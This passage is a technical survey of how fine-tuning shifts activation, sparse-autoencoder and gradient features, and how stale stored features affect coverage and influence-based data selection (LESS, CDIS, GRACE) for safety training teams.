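Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained all the parameters of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, then compared its activations with the original model's on 100 held-out examples of the same kind. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 at layer 7, 0.996 at layer 13 and 0.980 at layer 22 of 26. Layer 22 activations moved further after the same amount of training on logical inference (0.960) or arithmetic problems (0.968).

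If an example's unit-length feature vectors before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of 0.98, the example has moved a distance of 0.2. Two different prompts with a cosine of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart, so an example can move further than the distance to its nearest neighbour. If the neighbour moves with it, coverage doesn't change. When Chopra subtracted the average change and analysed the rest, one direction accounted for 89 percent of the variance at layer 7 but only 20 percent at layer 22. The remaining movement at layer 22 was spread over many more directions, so it could rearrange neighbours in more ways.

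An average can also hide large changes on a minority of tokens. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on the same web text. Depending on the layer, a median of 12 to 18 percent of tokens across the models had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two versions. Turning a base model into a chat model takes much more training than a single feedback round, so a team should see lower percentages from one round to the next.

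Chopra's feature counts are weak evidence for what he also concludes, that safety training changes early layers more than other kinds of training do. He counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but his procedure retrieves the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. His cosines for the same run show layer 22 changing much more than layer 7.

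### Coverage over sparse-autoencoder features

Coverage can be measured with a sparse autoencoder as well as by distances between activations. The autoencoder breaks each activation down into features that are often easier to interpret, such as "mathematical expressions" or "refusal phrasing", and a team can count how many of these features its labelled examples activate.

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

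$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. Because the decoder can use only a few directions at a time, each direction tends to represent one recognisable concept. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to select instruction data in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with $K=128$, and counted a feature as active in an example if its value was above 10. Both of their selection methods go through the data from the longest instruction to the shortest and record the features covered so far.

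- SAE-GreedSelect takes an example if it activates at least one feature that is not yet covered. If a pass through the data ends before the budget runs out, the method clears the record and starts another pass.
- SAE-SimScale takes an example if it activates less than 80 percent of the features already covered. It is meant for larger selections, where new features become hard to find.

GreedSelect accepts the first example that adds anything rather than the one that adds most, so the order of the data matters. Order may matter even more for SimScale. Once the record is more than 1.25 times as large as any single example's feature set, no example can reach the 80 percent limit, and the rule as printed accepts everything. SimScale would then take the longest instructions. The actual code may differ from the printed rule, but SimScale's results were close to those of a baseline that selects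 the longest instructions.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the selected data and tested how well it followed checkable instructions, such as using a keyword three times. With data from the WizardLM collection, they measured the percentage of instructions followed under the more lenient scoring.

| Selection method | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
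| SAE-GreedSelect | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| SAE-SimScale | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Filter on cosine similarity of Llama-3-8B embeddings | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Intention tags | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Longest instructions | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |

Training on all 70,000 examples gave 52.0, and GreedSelect came close with 3,000. Its advantage was not consistent. With 5,000 examples from another collection, Alpaca, GreedSelect scored 39.0, while training on the longest instructions scored 42.0. Length is also hard to separate from coverage, because the number of active features in a text correlated with its length at 0.92. A safety team using this method would tend to pick long prompts and could miss dangerous requests that are short.

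The dictionary came from a different model than the one being trained, so it could not go out of date in these experiments. A dictionary from Gemma worked about as well. A dictionary from the final layer gave better selections than one from two layers earlier. This is inconvenient for a team that wants to use its own model, because the final layers change most. Yang and colleagues leave preference data and safety for future work.

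*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts coverage during training while keeping the features fixed. It gives each example one score for activating features that are common in the dataset and another for activating rare ones. The method favours common features in early epochs and rare ones in later epochs. A penalty of $\lambda\log(1+u)$ lowers the priority of an example that training has already used $u$ times. The method calculates both scores once, by default from a separate pretrained encoder. The schedule depends on the epoch number, not on whether the model has learned the common features. Four of the paper's five datasets are image classification, and none involves human preferences.

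### Whether an old dictionary still describes a new checkpoint

A team that has trained a dictionary on its round-one model would like to keep using it, because training a new one every round would be expensive. Overall, old dictionaries reconstruct later activations fairly well. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a dictionary trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat model.

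Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained variance grew by about 5 percent when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat model replaced the base model, so most of the loss came from the change of text. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9 percent better than those transferred from the base models.

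Even when the dictionary still works, the same text can activate different features after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues compared the features active in the base and chat models on the tokens whose activations had changed most, and the two sets shared only 10 to 50 percent of their combined features. A team can therefore often keep an old dictionary, but it should replace its stored lists of which features each example activates by running the examples through the current model and encoding them again.

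Chopra's safety run shows the same problem on a smaller scale. He used one frozen dictionary of 262,144 features to encode activations from before and after training. The table compares the safety run with the run on logical inference.

| Layer | Activation cosine, safety | Dictionary-feature cosine, safety | Activation cosine, inference | Dictionary-feature cosine, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
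| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Much of the drop came early. At layer 22, the dictionary-feature cosine in the safety run had fallen to 0.762 after 400 examples. The encoder sets values below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. Some of these switches may matter little, since a large dictionary can contain several features for nearly the same concept. But a coverage score that counts active features would register every switch.

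Feature movement matters most for safety when it affects refusal. For Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 dictionary features most specific to harmful prompts in the base model and the 64 most specific in the chat model. Only five features appeared in both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70 percent. The two models received differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the difference between the lists. The result still suggests that most of the features a team would have used to cover harmful requests before training do not control refusal afterwards.

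### Features that training creates

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new situations. If it also creates new features, an old dictionary has no entries for them. Suppose a dictionary has two entries, for the first and second coordinates of an activation, and after safety training the model starts using the third coordinate to mark requests disguised as fiction. An ordinary request at (2, 0, 0) and a disguised one at (2, 0, 5) both activate only the first entry. If the team has labelled the ordinary request, the coverage score counts the disguised one as fully covered. Only the squared reconstruction error differs, at 0 for the ordinary request and 25 for the disguised one. In practice, a new direction may also partly overlap with old entries and activate them, which makes it harder to notice.

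Researchers look for new features with a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a single activation value but a separate decoder direction for each model. A feature whose direction has zero length in the base model but not in the chat model looks like one that chat training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found 3,176 such features between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, then showed that many of them were not new. The penalty that keeps the crosscoder sparse can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model uses it slightly. The base model may also express the same concept through a combination of other features.

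Minder and colleagues largely avoided both errors by using a training method that directly limits the number of active features. They still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information and several for different kinds of refusal. An old dictionary could lack a refusal feature and still reconstruct activations well overall, because a feature that is active on very few tokens contributes little to the total variance. It would be worth checking the reconstruction error on harmful prompts separately.

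Similar measurements for DPO are less informative about drift. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained crosscoders on models before and after six alignment methods. For DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, the crosscoder explained 77.6 percent of the variance in the base model and 77.0 percent in the trained one. But a crosscoder is trained on both models and learns separate directions for each, so it can explain them equally well even if the features have moved.

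### Stable features are not evidence of learning

None of these measurements show whether or how much a model learned from its training examples. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task about equally well, yet one kept nearly the same feature geometry and the other's changed a great deal.

In *Every Part Has Its Role*, models whose final-layer features had moved furthest from the base model tended to reach a lower loss in further training but to be worse at predicting held-out text. The correlations were modest, with absolute values of about 0.38 and 0.35.

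If a team trains a model on 50 harmful requests disguised as fiction and the features barely move, the coverage score stays excellent whether or not the model now refuses such requests. To find out whether it does, the team has to test the model on similar requests left out of training and read the responses.

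## How far gradient features move, and refreshing part of a stored set

Gradient features can go out of date even when activations barely move, because they also depend on how wrong the model is about each example. Most measurements of this come from methods that choose training data for a particular task by scoring each candidate's influence, which is roughly how much training on it would lower the model's loss on a few examples of that task. Influence and coverage scores measure different things, but both can start from a gradient for every candidate, and computing those gradients takes most of the compute.

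### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate influence from the effect of a single training step. Suppose the model takes one step of gradient descent on a training example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, moving its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. To a first approximation, the loss on a target example $z'$ changes by

$$\ell(z';\theta')-\ell(z';\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta),\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle$$

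If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$.

The gradients change during training, so a full estimate needs several checkpoints. But those checkpoints depend on the training data, which the method has not yet chosen. Xia and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up run, training low-rank adapters on a random 5 percent of the pool for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each one.

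They then compute a gradient for every candidate at every checkpoint. Language models usually train with the Adam optimiser, which doesn't step along the raw gradient. It keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. LESS therefore replaces each candidate's gradient with $\Gamma$, the update Adam would make, using the running averages from the warm-up run. A random projection shortens each vector to 8,192 numbers, and the final score adds up the similarities:

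$$\text{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch.

Llama 2 7B reached 56.2 on a multilingual question-answering test after training on the top-scoring 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. It reached 52.7 after training on a random 5 percent and 54.0 after training on the whole pool. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and choosing the data from the stored gradients took less than a minute.

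When Xia and colleagues took gradients from the pretrained model without a warm-up, the average score over three tests was 46.2, about the same as random selection at 46.0. The warm-up raised it to 49.3. Warming up on the entire pool raised the score only from 49.3 to 50.5, and using one warm-up checkpoint instead of four lowered it from 49.3 to 47.8. They conclude that gradient features "change substantially at the start of instruction tuning" and much less afterwards.

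This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing the accuracy of the trained models, not their gradients. The pretrained model also came without Adam's running averages, so that comparison changed the scoring formula as well as the checkpoint. Four checkpoints might also beat one simply because averaging reduces noise.

### Why an average over past checkpoints doesn't predict a later one

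Averaging makes sense for LESS because the method selects data for a new run that starts from the original model and should pass through stages similar to those of the warm-up. By round three, however, a team's model has already passed through those stages and will continue from where it is.

The weights make the mismatch worse. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over four epochs, its averages for the four epochs are in the ratio 7 : 5 : 3 : 1, so the earliest checkpoint gets 44 percent of the weight and the latest gets 6 percent. Suppose example A scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 at the four checkpoints, while example B scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted averages are 0.28 for A and 0.09 for B, so LESS ranks A higher, even though at the latest checkpoint training on A would raise the target loss and training on B would lower it.

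Reversals like this happen. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the features of various animals and plants. The network learned broad distinctions before fine ones. Training on "dog" helped it learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made sparrows harder to learn once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining the network without "dog" gave the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also found a reversal in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere.

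Lee and colleagues warn that adding up influence across checkpoints can make helpful and harmful effects cancel out. Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, also object to such sums because early parameters often differ too much from later ones. They instead recompute influence for each training batch, and save time by taking gradients only at the model's output. An example's effect could plausibly reverse during safety training too, although none of these experiments tested this. For instance, an example of refusing a request for violence might first help the model refuse other dangerous requests and later push it to refuse harmless ones.

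An example's influence also depends on what the model trains on afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final loss would change if one removed an example from the single step that used it and left the rest of the run alone. For an example $z$ used at step $s$ of a run that ends at step $T$, the change is approximately

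$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

$H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch $k$, and the product carries the effect of $z$ through every later step. Wang, Song and colleagues approximate $H_k$ by summing $gg^\top$ over the gradients $g$ of the examples in the batch. Under this approximation, a later step on an example with the same gradient as $z$ multiplies the effect of $z$ by $1-\eta\|g\|^2$. If that factor is 0.9, ten such steps reduce the effect to about 35 percent of its original size. A label from round one therefore has less effect on the final model if later rounds contain many similar examples, and no gradient stored in round one could reflect this.

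They also found that when they trained Pythia-410M, influence was high for a very short period at the start, low for a long time, and then rose again. Choosing data carefully in only the early and late periods, less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as doing so throughout. This was pretraining from scratch, so a safety team can't use the result to decide which rounds should get its compute.

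Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, give a more direct indication of how quickly gradients go out of date. They score an example by how far its gradient moves the model towards its final parameters. Exact scores need the model's parameters at every step, so they use a saved checkpoint to approximate the next 1,000 steps. On Pythia-70M, this approximation was much less accurate early in training than late. Its rank correlation with the exact scores was 0.59 from step 1,000, 0.81 from step 10,000 and 0.95 from step 100,000.

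The ranking also depends on which checkpoint is used as the endpoint for measuring progress. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for 143,000 steps, using step 140,000 instead of the final step hardly changed the ranking, but using much earlier checkpoints changed it markedly.

### A stable ranking can still give a different selection

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, by Jianchang Su, Yifan Zhang and Wei Zhang, measures how quickly LESS-style scores age during fine-tuning. The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, and warmed up each model with low-rank adapters for 132 steps on a small part of Dolly, a dataset of general instructions. The main candidate pool held 5,000 Dolly examples and 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They drew three such pools for Qwen, and also tried a pool with FLAN-v2 instructions in place of Dolly. The target was either GSM8K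 or MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and they selected the top 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates.

They stored every candidate's gradient $g_i$ at step 80 and reused it at step 120. The average gradient $v$ of the target examples was always fresh, which costs little because GSM8K needed only 100 of them. The stale and fresh scores are

$$\tilde s_i=\langle g_i^{80},v^{120}\rangle,\qquad s_i=\langle g_i^{120},v^{120}\rangle$$

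The stale score combines vectors from two checkpoints, which can badly distort distances between activations. Combining them is safer here because a gradient's coordinates correspond to particular parameters, and every projection used the same random matrix. The method also compares the candidates only with a single current vector.

Over those 40 steps, the rank correlation between stale and fresh scores was between 0.952 and 0.991 in all seven combinations of model, pool and target. Selection overlap, the share of the fresh selection that was also in the stale selection, was only 0.78 to 0.90.

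These figures are compatible because rank correlation covers the whole pool, while selection depends only on which candidates fall above the cutoff. Suppose the candidates ranked 801 to 1,000 swap places with those ranked 1,001 to 1,200, and the other 9,600 keep their ranks. The rank correlation is still 0.9999, but 20 percent of the selected candidates have been replaced.

A high correlation is also easier to reach when the pool has two very different sources. If every mathematics problem scored higher than every general instruction at both checkpoints, the correlation would be about 0.75 even if the order within each half were random. A team should therefore measure selection overlap directly, or at least calculate the correlation separately for each kind of prompt.

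Overlap kept falling as training continued. In a longer Qwen run, gradients from step 80 recovered 74 percent of the selection after 80 steps and 69 percent after 240. Gradients from step 40 went out of date faster. With Qwen, they recovered only 63 percent after 40 steps, even though the rank correlation was still above 0.91.

The learning rate may explain part of this difference. In the 132-step run, it fell steadily towards zero. Under the published settings, it averaged more than half its peak between steps 40 and 80, but only about a quarter between steps 80 and 120. The model probably moved less in the later interval for that reason alone. A new round of safety training would normally restart the learning-rate schedule, so its first 40 steps could make the gradients more out of date than the 0.78 to 0.90 range suggests.

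### Refreshing the top of the ranking

The changes that matter happen near the cutoff, so a team can recompute the gradients there and keep the rest. Su, Zhang and Zhang call their version Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS). It works in five steps:

1. Score every candidate using its stored gradient and the fresh target gradient.
2. Recompute the gradients of the top fraction $p$ of candidates by stale score, and calculate their exact scores.
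3. Fit a straight line, $a\tilde s+b$, that predicts the exact scores from the stale ones on these candidates.
4. Use the line to adjust the stale scores of all the other candidates, and put the new gradients into the store.
5. Select the highest scores within quotas for data source and prompt length.

The adjustment in step 4 puts old and new scores on the same scale. Suppose training has reduced every score by 40 percent. A refreshed candidate whose score was 10 now has a score of 6, so a worse candidate with an unadjusted stale score of 7 would rank above it. The adjustment made almost no difference from step 80 to step 120 when $p$ was at least 0.2. It helped more with smaller refreshes or older gradients.

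Su, Zhang and Zhang prove when a partial refresh recovers the selection exactly. Let $k$ be the number of examples to select from $N$ candidates, and let $\tau$ be the lowest fresh score in the true top $k$. Assume that the fresh scores are distinct and $a$ is positive, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the adjusted stale scores:

$$\varepsilon=\max_i|s_i-(a\tilde s_i+b)|$$

Their Proposition 1 states that partial refresh selects exactly the true top $k$ if it recomputes every candidate with

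$$a\tilde s_i+b\ge\tau-\varepsilon$$

Every member of the true top $k$ has a fresh score of at least $\tau$, so its adjusted stale score is at least $\tau-\varepsilon$ and the refresh includes it. Any candidate left out has an adjusted score below $\tau-\varepsilon$, too low to displace a true member. The other refreshed candidates have exact scores below $\tau$.

This guarantee holds only if the refresh includes all $k$ true members, so $p$ must be at least $k/N$. The refresh also needs a margin for candidates whose stale scores are close to the cutoff. A smaller refresh could still succeed by luck, for instance if the stale selection was already correct.

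The measurements follow this rule closely. The selection fraction was 0.1, and on the first Qwen pool stale scores recovered 85.6 percent of the top 1,000. Refreshing 5 percent of the pool raised this only to 85.9 percent, because most of the rechecked examples were going to stay in the selection anyway. Refreshing 10 percent gave 89.4 percent. This exposed some examples that should drop out, but their replacements were still chosen using stale scores. Refreshing 20 percent gave 99.9 percent, and 30 percent recovered the selection exactly. A 30 percent refresh was also exact in the other six combinations. Refreshing a random 30 percent of the pool recovered only 89 to 92 percent.

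The team choosing 5,000 examples from 200,000 is selecting 2.5 percent of the candidates, so the guarantee requires refreshing at least that fraction plus a margin. The team can't calculate the margin from the proposition in advance, because $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on fresh scores it doesn't have. Since $\varepsilon$ is a maximum, one candidate with a badly outdated gradient can make the required refresh very large.

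### Recovering a diverse selection

The top 1,000 examples by influence are not a diverse set. With GSM8K as the target, they were all mathematics problems, with no general instructions, on all three Qwen pools. CDIS therefore takes 500 examples from each source and spreads them evenly over four bands of prompt length.

These quotas make partial refresh less accurate if the team refreshes the candidates with the highest scores overall. Most of those candidates are mathematics problems, so the general instructions keep their old gradients, but the quotas still require 500 of them. Refreshing the top 30 percent within each combination of source and length largely solves the problem with the same amount of compute. The table shows selection overlap from step 80 to step 120 with the quotas.

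| Model and target | Stored gradients only | Refresh top 30% overall | Refresh top 30% of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K (three pools) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.996–0.999 |
| Qwen, GSM8K (pool with FLAN-v2) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.000 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.992 |
| Qwen, MMLU (two pools) | 0.70–0.73 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.92–0.98 |

The examples that the overall refresh missed were all general instructions when GSM8K was the target and all mathematics problems when MMLU was the target.

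A safety team could make the same mistake by refreshing only the prompts that look most like known attacks. The features of all other prompts would then be out of date, including those in the rare categories that a diversity rule is supposed to find. Refreshing some prompts within each group avoids this as long as the team can define the groups, but it might not refresh any examples of a kind of attack that nobody has named.

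### Checking the refresh, and repeating it

A refreshed candidate has both a stale score and an exact one. Su, Zhang and Zhang use the rank correlation between the two scores as a warning sign, which requires no extra gradient computation. The table shows results for one Qwen pool with GSM8K as the target, where the top 30 percent was refreshed and selection used no quotas.

| Gradients stored at step | Used at step | Agreement on refreshed candidates | Overlap before refresh | Overlap after refresh |
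|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 120 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 80 | 240 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 80 | 320 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

In all 14 measured intervals, agreement was within 0.07 of the overlap before refresh. Partial refresh recovered at least 98 percent of the selection whenever agreement was above 0.68, and less than 95 percent whenever it was below 0.65. Teams should set their own thresholds, because these come from a few closely related runs and all four poor results came from Qwen gradients stored at step 40.

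Refreshing the same store repeatedly saves more computation. On the longer Qwen run, Su, Zhang and Zhang computed all the gradients at step 80, then refreshed 30 percent of them at each of steps 160, 240 and 320. This took 1.9 gradients per candidate, compared with 4 for recomputing them all each time. Refreshing the candidates with the highest scores overall kept the overlap at 0.98 or better without quotas, but only at 0.75 to 0.82 with them. Refreshing the highest scores within each group raised the overlap with quotas to about 0.94.

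However, a store refreshed this way contains gradients of different ages, and one adjustment line may not fit them all. In a Llama run that began at step 40 and refreshed within groups, the overlap with quotas was 0.55 after the second refresh, slightly worse than the 0.57 from never refreshing. The agreement check was 0.87, which would not have indicated a problem. Fitting a separate line for each age of gradient, after recomputing a random 5 percent of each age group, raised the overlap to 0.88. The random samples could also help detect low-scoring candidates that should have risen, since agreement among the highest-scoring candidates is little evidence about them.

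### Costs and accuracy

On one A6000 GPU, computing gradients for all 10,000 candidates with Qwen took 3,936 seconds, and refreshing 30 percent took 1,087. A cycle with a partial refresh was 3.4 times faster than one with a full recomputation, counting the time for target gradients and selection. The first cycle saves no time because the team has to build the store, so the overall speedup is 1.5 times for two cycles and 2.3 times for five. At the same rate, a full pass over 200,000 candidates would take about 22 hours, and a 30 percent refresh would take about 6.

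Su, Zhang and Zhang then trained Qwen on each selection of 1,000 examples and tested it on GSM8K and ASDiv, another set of mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three pools. In this test, CDIS refreshed the examples with the highest scores overall, rather than those with the highest scores in each group.

| Selection | Candidate gradients recomputed | GSM8K | ASDiv |
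|---|---|---|---|
| Top influence scores, no quotas | all | 0.263 | 0.163 |
| Random, matched to the prompt lengths of that selection | none | 0.323 | 0.170 |
| Random | none | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| CDIS with quotas | 30% | 0.510 | 0.319 |
| Influence scores with quotas | all | 0.553 | 0.339 |

Selecting by fresh scores without a diversity rule did worst, even though the test was in mathematics and every selected example was a mathematics problem. The selected problems had a narrow range of lengths, and the model reached its lowest training loss on them. Random examples of similar lengths also did worse than random examples from the whole pool, so the narrow range of lengths probably explains part of the failure.

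The 4.3-point gap between CDIS and full recomputation is harder to interpret because training is noisy. When Su, Zhang and Zhang retrained the same selections with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.25 points, so the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Still, CDIS probably does reduce accuracy compared with full recomputation. On the two pools they retrained, it was worse in every matched pair of runs, by an average of 4.9 points on one pool and 7.5 on the other. On the third pool, which they didn't retrain, it had been better by 2.4 points.

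The choice of quotas mattered far more than this. In single runs on 200 GSM8K problems, with all scores fresh, an even split between the two sources gave 0.655, a split of 70 percent mathematics to 30 percent general instructions gave 0.400, and quotas on length alone gave 0.100. So the large advantage over random selection depends on a diversity rule that happens to suit this pool, and a safety team would have to find one that suits its own pool.

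One variant came closer to measuring diversity in the model's own features. It grouped candidates by clustering their stored gradients instead of using source labels. On one pool, this scored 0.579 with all scores fresh and 0.468 with a 30 percent refresh, while random selection scored 0.529. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 11-point drop is just under two standard deviations of the training noise. Still, the drop suggests that a partial refresh might lower the score more when the diversity rule itself relies on stale features.

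Evidence also conflicts on whether gradients from one model can be used to choose data for another. Su, Zhang and Zhang trained Mistral-7B on examples chosen with Qwen's gradients and quotas, and it scored about 0.40 with either full or partial refresh, against 0.43 for random examples. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B scored 61.7 on the multilingual test when trained on data chosen with Llama 2 7B, compared with 56.9 for random data. Data chosen with small Pythia models, however, helped Llama 2 7B little or not at all. Two checkpoints of one model should have much more in common than Qwen and Mistral do, but that doesn't guarantee that old gradients will still be useful for choosing data.

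### From influence scores to coverage

All the CDIS measurements come from supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, over at most 240 steps. None used preference data or safety prompts. The scores also measure influence on a chosen target, so they can stay the same while coverage changes greatly.

Training can change a coverage score without changing an influence score, because coverage depends on a gradient's components in all directions, while influence depends only on its component along the target gradient. Suppose two candidates and the target all have the gradient (1, 0), and training changes the second candidate's gradient to (1, 3). Its inner product with the target gradient is still 1, so its influence score hasn't changed. But the two candidates are now 3 apart, so if the team has labelled only the first, the labelled set covers the second much less well than before.

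Proposition 1 doesn't carry over to coverage either. It assumes that the team can correct each candidate's score by recomputing one gradient. In greedy k-centre selection, a candidate's priority also depends on the gradient of its nearest labelled example, and that priority can change after each pick. Refreshing only some of the gradients would also mean measuring distances between vectors from different checkpoints. A straight line can put scores from different checkpoints on one scale, but it can't correct the directions of the gradients.

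The sign of an unlabelled preference pair's influence score is unknown until someone labels the pair, because the label sets the direction of the DPO gradient. A team could rank such pairs by the size of the score, but the label for a high-scoring pair could either help with the target or do harm.

In reinforcement learning, the responses go out of date along with the gradients. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model and reuses them to estimate the gradients of later versions, which avoids generating new responses every round. The approximation requires the later model's output probabilities to stay close to the starting model's. A coverage score built from these gradients would still describe the starting model's responses rather than the current model's.

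## Checking whether stored features need updating

A partial refresh uses compute every round, even when the features haven't changed. A team can instead recompute the features of a small sample, compare them with the stored ones, and run a larger update only if they differ too much. At the speed of the CDIS runs, computing gradients for a sample of 2,000 candidates would take about 13 minutes, compared with 22 hours for the full pool of 200,000.

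How much compute the test saves depends on how often it triggers an update. If the test takes 5 percent of the compute of a full recomputation and triggers one in half of the rounds, the team uses 55 percent of the compute it would need to recompute every round. The danger is that the test passes even though the features have changed, because it sampled the wrong examples or measured the wrong quantity.

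### How GRACE decides when to update

*GRACE* (Tang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a method of this kind for choosing training data during supervised fine-tuning. For every example, GRACE stores an activation feature, which is the average of the final layer's hidden states, and an importance score, $I(x)=\|p-t\|$, which is the length of the prediction error that also appears in the last-layer gradient. Both are first computed with a copy of the model that has had a short warm-up run.

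GRACE then links the examples into a graph. Two examples share an edge only if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, and the edge's weight, $w_{ij}=\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/100)$, falls as the distance between their activation features $h_i$ and $h_j$ grows.

Training runs in intervals. At the start of each one, GRACE draws a random part of the dataset and greedily selects examples from it, using facility location over the activation features together with a score that favours examples of moderate difficulty. At the end of the interval it does the following:

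1. **Test the importance scores.** GRACE samples the examples it has just trained on and measures how much their scores have changed. If the average change is no more than a threshold, it keeps everything as it is.
2. **Choose what to recompute.** Otherwise, it ranks all examples by the age of their stored score times how far that score differs from their neighbours' scores. It works down the ranking until it reaches a fixed budget, skipping neighbours of examples it has already taken.
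3. **Spread the new scores.** If an example has recomputed neighbours that are similar enough, its score moves halfway towards their weighted average.
4. **Test the activation features.** GRACE measures how far the features of the recomputed examples have moved. If the average distance exceeds a second threshold, it stores the new features and moves those of similar neighbours halfway towards them.
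5. **Repair the graph.** It searches for new neighbours only around the examples whose features changed.

The change in step 1 is relative to the current score. If an example's score was 0.5 during the interval and is now 0.4, the change is 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. GRACE keeps the scores it computes during training, so the test only has to run the current model on the sample.

The ranking in step 2 uses the formula

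$$s(x_i)=(t-t_i)\left|I(x_i)-\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}I(x_j)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}\right|$$

where $t$ is the current step, $t_i$ is the step at which GRACE last updated example $i$, and the sums run over its neighbours in the graph. An example that is 100 steps old, with a score of 0.7 among neighbours averaging 0.4, gets a priority of 30. One that is 300 steps old, with a score of 0.50 among neighbours averaging 0.49, gets only 3.

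### What GRACE's tests can miss

The first test samples only data the model has recently trained on. Training acted directly on those examples, so their scores may change more than most, and the test may lead to an update that the rest of the dataset doesn't need. The test can also miss drift in the rest of the dataset. For example, if GRACE has not recently selected any harmful requests disguised as fiction, the features of those requests can change by any amount without affecting the test.

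The order of the tests is another problem for a team that cares about coverage. GRACE tests the activation features in step 4 only if the model's error, measured in step 1, has changed enough. If the features change while the errors on recent examples stay about the same, GRACE keeps the old features. A labelling team should test the features directly.

Even after an update starts, the ranking can miss an entire tight cluster of examples. If they all have the same stored score, none differs from its neighbours, so each gets zero priority however old its score is. The model's behaviour on the whole cluster may have changed since those scores were stored. Recomputing any feature older than a fixed limit would be a simple safeguard.

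Spreading activation features through the graph creates the mixing problem described earlier. Suppose the stored features of A and B are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and training shifts every feature by (10, 0). The true distance between A and B is still 1. If GRACE recomputes B, it stores B at (11, 0) and moves A halfway to B, to (5.5, 0), so the two appear to be 5.5 apart. Adding B's movement to A's old position would put A at (10, 0), which is correct. This would work when neighbours move together, but not when training separates them.

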